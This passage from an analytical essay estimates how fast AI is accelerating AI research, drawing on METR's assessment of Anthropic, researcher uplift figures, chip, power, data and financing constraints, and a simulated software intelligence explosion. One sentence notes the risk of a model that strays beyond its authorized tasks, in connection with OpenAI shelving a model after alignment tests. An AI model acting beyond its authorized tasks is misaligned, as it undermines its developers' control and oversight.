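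A reliable check on the answers can supply an outside signal. In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, a model tries each problem many times, a program tests the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The model writes all the data, but the program's tests determine what is kept. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank such signals from formal proof checkers down to a model's evaluation of its own work, and they find that systems with stronger signals improve more. Without an outside signal, models may mostly make their work more like their usual output. In a study of literary translation described in the survey, nine language models revised drafts, and the revisions improved style and fluency but did much less to correct the meaning.

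Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to start from. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, 16 attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. If it succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, that chance is under 2%, so there is usually no success to reinforce. Forethought cites this as a reason to think reinforcement learning barely works below a certain model size. This threshold resembles the minimum population size under a strong Allee effect, below which a population tends to die out.

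Checkers that make mistakes also slow the loop. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also one in ten wrong ones. On problems that the model gets right 20% of the time, 71% of the accepted answers are correct. On harder problems that it gets right 2% of the time, only 17% are, and training on them would mostly reinforce errors. A checker that works well on today's problems can therefore fail on the harder ones that a better model would need to learn from, unless the checker improves too.

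## Observations from inside AI companies

A few companies have enough chips to test research ideas at the largest scale, but they publish little about the results. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers study its internal data and judge how much AI was speeding up its work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The researchers came from METR, which also ran the speedrun experiment. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Bot Mutiny's news summary of the assessment, reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025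 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on how one analyzes the scores. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which could exaggerate the speedup, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR judges overall that progress is about twice as fast as before, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

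Including the scores of unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change of pace. The internal models' scores don't fit that reading.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this a very uncertain guess. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration has come from people working with AI rather than from a closed loop.

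METR found no strong diminishing returns and no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence that no negative feedback is about to stop the loop, but it covers only one year and reveals little about later limits. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found each one weak or expected the company to overcome it by spending more.

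In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment for the work.

Another indicator points to a similar speedup. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

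### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.)

The first step is to separate the contribution of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency and training compute each tripled every year, together equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase. If larger training runs still contribute only a factor of three, algorithms have to contribute the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of progress at their earlier rate. If algorithms had accounted for two-thirds of past progress instead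 of half, they would need to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step accounts for the compute used in experiments. If labor and experiment compute have equal weight, as in the multiplicative formula discussed earlier, and compute stays on its old path, the speedup in labor must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, which gives a labor uplift of 4 to 9.

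Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips roughly offset this depletion. The uplift from AI has to keep rising to sustain a higher pace. Cotra therefore guesses that today's uplift is about 10, and notes that Anthropic employees informally report about 12.

The third step may matter most for negative feedback, and a simple calculation shows that its effect can grow quickly. The table gives the labor uplift needed to keep algorithms advancing at two or three times their old pace. It assumes that efficiency used to triple every year, labor and compute have equal weight, and λ and β in the Jones law are both 1.

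| Time since the speedup began | Algorithms twice as fast | Algorithms three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 |
| 3 months | 7 | 27 |
| 6 months | 12 | 81 |

If the difficulty of finding ideas grows more slowly, with β at 0.5, the uplifts after six months are 7 and 27. So Cotra's figure of 10 is fairly modest for an acceleration that began about a year ago. Unless something other than labor also contributed, an uplift of 10 requires either that the difficulty of finding ideas grows slowly or that the speedup in algorithms is near the bottom of the range.

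Cotra's tenfold uplift is in speed rather than headcount, so every researcher would get ten days' work done in a day. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring more people, however many it hired. The Jones law suggests why. If λ is 0.6 because researchers duplicate work, and labor and compute again have equal weight, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about 39 times as many researchers.

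Cotra derived the tenfold uplift by assuming that negative feedbacks are already strong enough to reduce it to a doubling of progress, so the uplift can't also be evidence of how strong they are. The only independent check in the argument is the employees' own estimate. If the true uplift is much smaller, either the feedbacks are weaker than Cotra assumes or researchers also had other resources, such as more chips.

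### The contribution of research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is not the compute researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to:

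labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI triples what researchers can do. With the same amount of compute, software progress would be only 1.8 times as fast, and each additional chip would be worth more because there would be more good ideas to test. If the price of compute doesn't change, it would pay to add chips until research compute had tripled as well. Software progress would then be three times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%.

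Applied to METR's figure, this splits the 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with the remaining 20% unexplained. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives these numbers. It also quotes one Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code.

The weakest assumption is that the price of chips stays constant. A company has to buy extra chips or take them from training and paying customers, and both get more expensive as it adds more. If the cost of each additional chip rises steeply enough, AI accounts for more of the combined effect of labor and compute. But for AI's share to reach 80%, that cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubled. If labor and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

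For AI to deserve 80% of the credit, Anthropic would have to have moved its compute so slowly that after a whole year it had made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli finds that very hard to believe. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in research compute for coding models supports Tadepalli's doubt, although that compute ran AI workers rather than experiments. If Anthropic already gave experiments about 90% of its research and development compute, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, it could not have gained much by taking chips from final training runs, and most of the extra compute must have come from a larger total.

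Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. But steady fourfold annual growth can't by itself explain why progress sped up in late 2025, because spending was already growing that fast before then. Tadepalli's argument requires research compute in particular to have risen above its old trend, and Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether it did.

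Figures on how AI companies allocate compute may eventually become public. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies report this allocation, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. But during METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

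Both attributions can be correct in one sense, because the extra chips and the AI agents that wrote code for more experiments might each have been much less useful without the other. METR may have counted the extra compute as part of AI's effect. The limit on the loop depends on how much AI could speed up progress if research compute could not rise above its old trend. In the example with equal past contributions from algorithms and training runs, a threefold labor uplift doubles the overall pace if research compute also triples, but raises it only to about 1.4 times the old pace if research compute stays on trend. A chip shortage could therefore remove more than half of the acceleration without any change in what AI can do.

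Tadepalli's account also requires a much smaller productivity uplift than Cotra's. Tripling software progress requires labor to become about 7.4 times as productive if labor alone drives the increase, but only three times as productive if compute keeps up.

### How much faster researchers work

Direct evidence on uplift could help decide between the two accounts. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

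Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated the research uplift from producing eight times as much code. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If coding and other work combine multiplicatively, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The overall speedup hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute for thinking and writing, researchers will spend less time on it as it gets faster to produce. Coding must then have become extremely fast for output to rise eightfold, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time on it, so a smaller coding speedup explains the same output.

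| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The eightfold figure also rules out the strictest bottleneck, in which every hour of other work needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, even instant coding could only double the total, because researchers could at most double the time they spent on other work. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, since lower values would mean that Anthropic's researchers hardly code at all. This σ describes how well tasks within a researcher's day substitute for each other, so it doesn't show how well labor can replace chips.

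The basic uplift estimate of 2.8 falls if the new code is worth less than the old. AI may help most with unimportant code, which would put the uplift at about 2.3 to 2.7. It may also write more lines to do the same job. In an experiment from early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the data were too sparse for a precise figure. Correcting for both effects lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI speeds up the rest of a researcher's work by 30%, the basic estimate rises to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

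If research compute stays fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research only 1.8 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. If compute rose in proportion, research would be 2.8 times as fast, which is about what Cotra's first step requires for overall progress to double. Kwa's estimate therefore fits better with Tadepalli's account than with a tenfold uplift. But the estimate is for the second quarter, and Anthropic's models improved between then and October.

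Employees give higher estimates. The fourfold uplift mentioned earlier was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought an uplift that large was very unlikely at the time.

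People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. METR criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. The twelvefold uplift that employees now report informally deserves at least as much caution. But the programmers in the early experiment used much weaker tools and had little experience with them, so we can't infer from their error how large the error is today.

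Randomized trials avoid this problem, although they can cover only a small part of research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The trial compared two models, so the speedup over working without AI should be larger. But the task had a clear numerical goal, and AI is best at that kind of work.

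### Where people still slow the work

Anthropic's tests show uneven gains. The company gives each new model a small research task that involves speeding up training code. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Overall progress has roughly doubled. Much of the difference must come from work that AI speeds up less, as Amdahl's law would predict, though the test's starting code also leaves unusually large room for improvement.

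Another experiment had AI agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% with 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which again suggests that compute for large experiments matters.

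Mythos Preview's 64% success rate against human choices, mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence of research judgment than it appears, because Anthropic selected the 129 moments tested from cases where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A tool that catches wrong turns is useful, but someone still has to notice when its advice is worse than the original plan.

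Reading agents' output takes human attention, which grows much more slowly than the number of agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Their output has strained human attention, as it did code review. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce, and the whole week if the output doubled again.

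Employees respond by reading less and building tools that monitor the agents for them. So far, these tools help only in part. When Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The company also has far more ideas and prototypes than it can pursue. Limited human attention will probably keep slowing progress until AI can judge which work deserves attention. How soon that will happen is harder to forecast than the growth in code.

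### Two skeptical cases

The technology writer Ramez Naam has questioned the measurement behind the first sign of a sharp acceleration, Mythos Preview's high score on Anthropic's internal index. He tried to convert the score to Epoch AI's public scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites his attempt and gives one reason for doubt, that Anthropic may optimize its models more for its own benchmarks than for those outsiders use. It also suggests that the jump came from an unusually large model and might be temporary.

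METR's evidence is hard to reconcile with the second explanation, since it rules out faster growth in training compute and includes later models. The doubt about the scale is more serious. If Anthropic's index overrated all its models by the same amount, their rate of improvement would be unaffected, but a bias that grew over time would look like acceleration. The figure of 1.4 with all developers included does not rule out such a bias.

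If Naam's doubt is correct, the uplift needed to explain the data is also smaller. In the example where algorithms and training runs once contributed equally, overall progress at 1.4 times the old pace requires algorithms to advance 1.8 times as fast. With fixed compute and equal weights, the initial labor uplift is then about 3 instead of 9, which is close to Kwa's estimate even without any extra research compute. This would remove much of the reason to believe in a tenfold uplift, but it would not show that AI fails to speed up research.

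Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that AI helps build better AI but doubts that the gains will compound into an explosion. Lambert argues that the process is lossy because each additional agent adds less, AI can automate only part of research, and compute and human organizations remain obstacles.

At Anthropic, code output has risen eightfold but the pace of progress has perhaps only doubled, while code review and human attention have become scarce. Even Cotra's tenfold labor uplift would raise research effort only about 3.2-fold if labor has half the weight among research inputs. That is well below the ninefold increase that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would have required by Opus 4.8. Still, a loop can accelerate even when it loses some of its gains. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, an informed skeptic, expected a speedup of only 1.15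 to 1.3 times this year, so the losses were smaller than he thought.

Code output is a rough indication of how uneven the process is. By Kwa's figures, output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when staff had Mythos Preview, and 8 times in the second. It more than doubled with the new model and then rose by about 40%. This could be the jump that the apple-picking model predicts after each major release, or just noise in a steady exponential trend. Three quarters of data are too few to tell which.

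If Lambert is right, the pace of progress should level off or fall once researchers have made the gains that current models allow. Leveling off would not be conclusive evidence that he is right, because ideas get harder to find. Sustaining progress at twice the old rate therefore requires research effort to grow faster than it used to, so AI could still be making researchers more productive every month even if progress stopped accelerating.

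## Supply estimates for chips, power, data and money

AI companies have bought more and more computing power to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Computing power requires chips, electricity and money, and training models also requires data. All four supplies have grown quickly so far, but they would respond very differently if AI research sped up.

### Chips

The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson found that their total computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

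The nine-month doubling time is a better guide to the future than the seven-month one. A stock can't keep growing faster than the additions to it, so if additions stay on trend, growth in the total will also slow to a nine-month doubling. Over three years, the total would then grow 16-fold instead of 36-fold. Additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, so the seven-month figure partly reflects a surge that has ended. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

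A chip factory that already exists can respond within months. Manufacturers make the part of a chip that does the calculations, the logic die, about 16 weeks before shipment, and join it to its memory about eight weeks before. A new factory takes two to four years, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). (CNAS is a Washington think tank.)

Until recently, AI companies could avoid that wait by outbidding phone makers for existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. If they could have taken over all the logic production, their use of it could have grown about eightfold without new factories. At threefold growth a year, they would reach that limit in less than two years.

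Capacity ran short sooner because the newest AI chips all need the same few production lines. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, was using about 70% of its 3-nanometer capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 it has run those lines near or above their planned limit, partly by postponing maintenance.

Once AI companies have taken what chipmaking capacity they can from other industries, the number of chips can grow only as fast as the factories do. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by single-digit percentages a year, according to Park (2026), a Korean report on the company's October earnings call. TSMC is now putting most of its new capacity into advanced chips. It expects to double its output of 2-nanometer chips in 2027, according to Zheng (2026), which covers the same call for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

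Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so even if the number of chips sold each year stopped growing, the computing power they add would still grow at about that rate. Some of the improvement came from using less precise arithmetic, with 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 32, and Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to reduce precision further.

Memory may be the input in shortest supply. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. The manufacturer SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. Customers have signed long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

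Chipmakers have reasons to build slowly. CNAS describes how customers placed duplicate orders during the shortage after the pandemic, so manufacturers expanded to meet demand that partly didn't exist. Repeated gluts have also reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. Much of today's shortage exists because TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand from AI took off.

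This resembles the delay in Hutchinson's equation, except that here the supply responds late. Suppliers could also end up with too much capacity later, a risk that Howell (2026) raises in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. TSMC tries to avoid a glut by checking whether its customers will have enough buildings, power and money to use the chips they order. It told investors in October that demand still exceeded supply after these checks.

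Forecasts of when the shortage will end have slipped. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive expected supply to meet demand in 2027, but by October the company expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to Zhang of the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, but the extra 3-nanometer factory it announced in October won't reach volume production until the first half of 2028.

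### Power

By late 2025, AI data centers had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts (GW), comparable to New York State's peak demand. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by 29% a year, doubling about every 2.7 years. If the total computing power of chips sold each year grows 2.5-fold annually, the electricity needed to run each year's chips almost doubles annually. If the chips sold in 2026 need 10 GW, those sold in 2029 would need about 72 GW, and all the chips sold over those four years would need about 140 GW.

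In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency projected much slower growth. It expected all the world's data centers, including those that don't run AI, to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 GW. That is a little more than double their use in 2024. Either the agency's projection is too low or the growth in chips has to slow before the end of the decade.

The International Energy Agency estimated that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, while a data center takes two or three. A company that can't wait for a grid connection can generate electricity on site, often with gas turbines, but these have waiting lists too.

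High electricity prices alone are unlikely to stop companies from building AI capacity. A gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion to build, according to an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive cited by The Information. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $10 billion a year. Running it around the clock uses about $700 million of electricity a year at $80 per megawatt-hour. If on-site power cost three times as much, the combined annual cost would rise by only 13%. A company might pay that to open a year earlier, but paying more doesn't help if it can't get turbines, transformers or permits.

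So far, local power limits have not stopped companies from building larger sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. CNAS reports that power was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025 but that chips became the tightest constraint in 2026, though this varies by company.

The two shortages can also prolong each other. A company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, so chipmakers have less reason to expand. If the power then arrives sooner than expected, there aren't enough chips to use it. Similarly, in some lakes and fields, adding one nutrient quickly makes another scarce.

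### Data

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that people have published about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable text. The largest training sets at the time had about 15 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year, fast enough to use the whole stock by around 2028. The estimate of the stock ranges from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, but at that growth rate, three times as much text would last only about 15 months longer.

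Training doesn't use up text, so companies that run out of new data can still train on what they have, but their datasets stop growing. Better algorithms can also learn more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who argue that most algorithmic progress works this way and that data will therefore not become a bottleneck, as well as others who expect good data to run short.

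Companies also pay for new data. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* in 2025 that laboratories pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that closely resemble a particular benchmark. Laboratories also buy practice tasks for reinforcement learning, such as a copy of a website where an agent must complete an order, and a program that checks the result. Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion on such tasks in a year, according to press reports from September 2025.

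Lambert thinks AI will find data work hard, because researchers make progress by looking closely at examples and following hunches, and models judge competing answers about as well as people do. A reader replied that the forecasts Lambert was criticizing assume AI that can do all of AI research, including the messy work on data. If so, the dispute is mainly about how long such a system will take to build, and a shortage of good tasks could delay it.

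### Money

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. Projections in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the figure above $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed this spending on course to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference.

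An increase from $700 billion to $1 trillion is a little over 40%. Chips also deliver about 32% more computation per dollar each year, so the larger budget would buy about 1.9 times as much new computing power as the year before, rather than 2.5 times. Unless these companies spend a larger share on chips or other buyers increase their purchases faster, the doubling time for new computing power would lengthen from nine months to about 13. Epoch AI thinks accelerating the buildout from here would require dramatic economic changes.

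The leading AI developers can still increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they started with a quarter of it and their use grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it after three years. Long before that, they would be competing for chips with companies that have their own uses for them.

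Borrowing has been surprisingly easy. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports nearly $50 billion of debt for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%.

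Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. On a panel hosted by The Information, executives of three cloud companies discussed the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. Both views could be right for different borrowers, since a smaller cloud company may not have a supplier like Broadcom behind it. Broadcom and Google also earn money from the same boom as the borrowers, so they could be in trouble just when lenders need them to pay on their guarantees.

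Investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. Park describes a sharp fall in Asian chip shares in October amid calls to slow AI development and doubts about funding. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on November 5. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) linked that drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

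Falling share prices don't cancel contracts that companies have already signed, but they make raising new money more expensive. The extra cost is small for the strongest borrowers. One more percentage point of interest on $34.5 billion is $345 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026. A refusal to lend would matter far more. The fall is a negative feedback to the extent that it happened because spending outpaced the companies' income, and an outside shock to the extent that the election caused it.

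### Supplies that grow because AI succeeds

Some of these supplies are fixed. Others grow at a rate that AI companies can hardly change, and a few grow faster when AI succeeds.

| Supply | Time to add more | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Public human text | Years, whatever companies pay | Nearly fixed stock |
| Chip capacity that other industries still use | Months | Fixed stock that AI companies are using up |
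| Transmission lines | 4–8 years | On its own schedule |
| Chip factories | 2–4 years | On its own schedule at first, later with AI revenue |
| Purpose-built training tasks | Varies with the task | With AI revenue and ability |
| Revenue and loans | Months | With AI's success |

A supply that grows with AI's success works like the carrying capacity in Cohen's population model, where each additional person makes room for c others. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 training tasks, and each one improves its models enough to earn the price of c more. If c is 0.8, the company can afford 5,000 tasks in total. If c is 1.2, each round of training pays for a larger one, and the supply of tasks speeds up progress instead of limiting it. The value of c falls as the company uses up the tasks that are cheap to make and check, and rises if AI learns to write good tasks itself.

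Money works similarly, through the revenue loop described earlier. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. But while chip factories can't keep up with demand, much of the extra money only raises prices. CNAS cites data showing that an H100, a chip from 2022, costs more to rent now than it did several years ago.

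Higher prices eventually lead to more factories. In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion during the year to expand capacity, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. By October it planned to spend $60–64 billion, and Zhang reports that analysts expect an average of $75 billion for 2027. Since a factory takes two to four years to build, this year's AI boom could greatly increase the supply of chips around 2029. The chip supply is close to fixed for a self-improvement loop that runs its course in a year, but growth in supply could speed up a loop that takes ten years.

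Success also increases competition for existing chips. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate for users grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The demand figure is very uncertain because it comes from token counts that mix small, cheap models with large ones. If it is roughly right, the ratio of demand to supply about triples each year. Research then becomes more expensive for a company, because it gives up more customer revenue for each chip it uses in experiments.

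Companies can't easily plan around this. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that AI laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand they will have. They lose money if they buy too much. If they buy too little, they lose customers and may also have to take chips away from research.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If this continues, the number of AI workers that hardware can run will grow faster than the computing power available for their training experiments. This gap would matter most if labor is a poor substitute for compute.

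### When people push back

AI growth also provokes responses from people, but these count as negative feedbacks only if AI growth makes them stronger. The 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz doesn't count because AI growth did not cause it, even though Epoch AI thought the crisis could slow data center expansion and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

Opposition to data centers is a better candidate for a negative feedback. More construction affects more neighbors and can raise more people's electricity bills, so resistance could grow with the industry. The United States matters most because 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone there, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But The Economist's count of at least 20 canceled projects covers only one quarter, and its significance depends on how many projects were proposed. Twenty cancellations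 would be a fifth of 100 projects but only a twentieth of 400. Evidence for a feedback would be a rise in the share of projects canceled as construction grows. Even then, some of the cancellations might only be delays.

Crowded review at arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, is a clearer feedback because more papers led directly to a stricter rule. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, while moderators saw more thin papers. On October 1 the site limited each person to two papers a month, which *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) describes as a stopgap in response to AI. The limit was weak because it didn't cap the number of people submitting, and Times Higher Education reported a record 42,152 submissions that October. The limit probably does little to slow the self-improvement loop, because AI companies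 can share results internally without posting them.

Safety testing affects the loop more directly. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a better model. Shelving a release also doesn't necessarily stop a company from using the model in its own research, although it is risky to do so with a model that strays beyond its authorized tasks.

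One shelved model could be a one-off failure. A better sign of a feedback is OpenAI's statement in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. If more capable models need more safeguards and testing, each advance lengthens the next generation time. This feedback would weaken if competition led a company to relax its requirements, or if AI systems took over much of the testing. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to know how long each model spent in safety testing and how often it failed, over several generations.

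## Forecasts and expert judgement

Safety testing could lengthen each turn of the loop, but most forecasts of the loop's speed assume that nobody deliberately slows it down. Much of the disagreement among these forecasts comes from which other constraints they include.

### A simulation in which returns run out

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate a company where AI has taken over all the research. Thirty AI workers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher. The number of chips stays fixed, so only software improves.

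The simulation has three main inputs:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves at the start of the simulation than it did in 2020–2024. It lies between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This r already allows for the fixed supply of experiment compute.
- The distance to the limit of software is 6–16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

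Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation with many random combinations of these values. In 57% of runs, at least three years of overall progress happened within one year, and in 18% of runs, at least ten years did. Because they attribute half of past progress to software, three years of overall progress require six years' worth of software improvement.

Under the Jones law, progress would accelerate forever with an r of 1.2. The simulation instead subtracts a fixed amount from r each time software doubles, so r reaches zero at the limit. With every input at its median, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, which takes less than five months. Progress is then only about a third faster than at the start, and it slows from there. In this typical case, the initial jump matters far more than the feedback that follows.

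The table shows how many years of progress the simulation's equations give in the first year if one input moves to the end of its range and the others stay at their medians.

| Input (lowest, median, highest) | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2, 8, 32) | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| r at the start (0.4, 1.2, 3.6) | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Years of progress to the limit (6, 11, 16) | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

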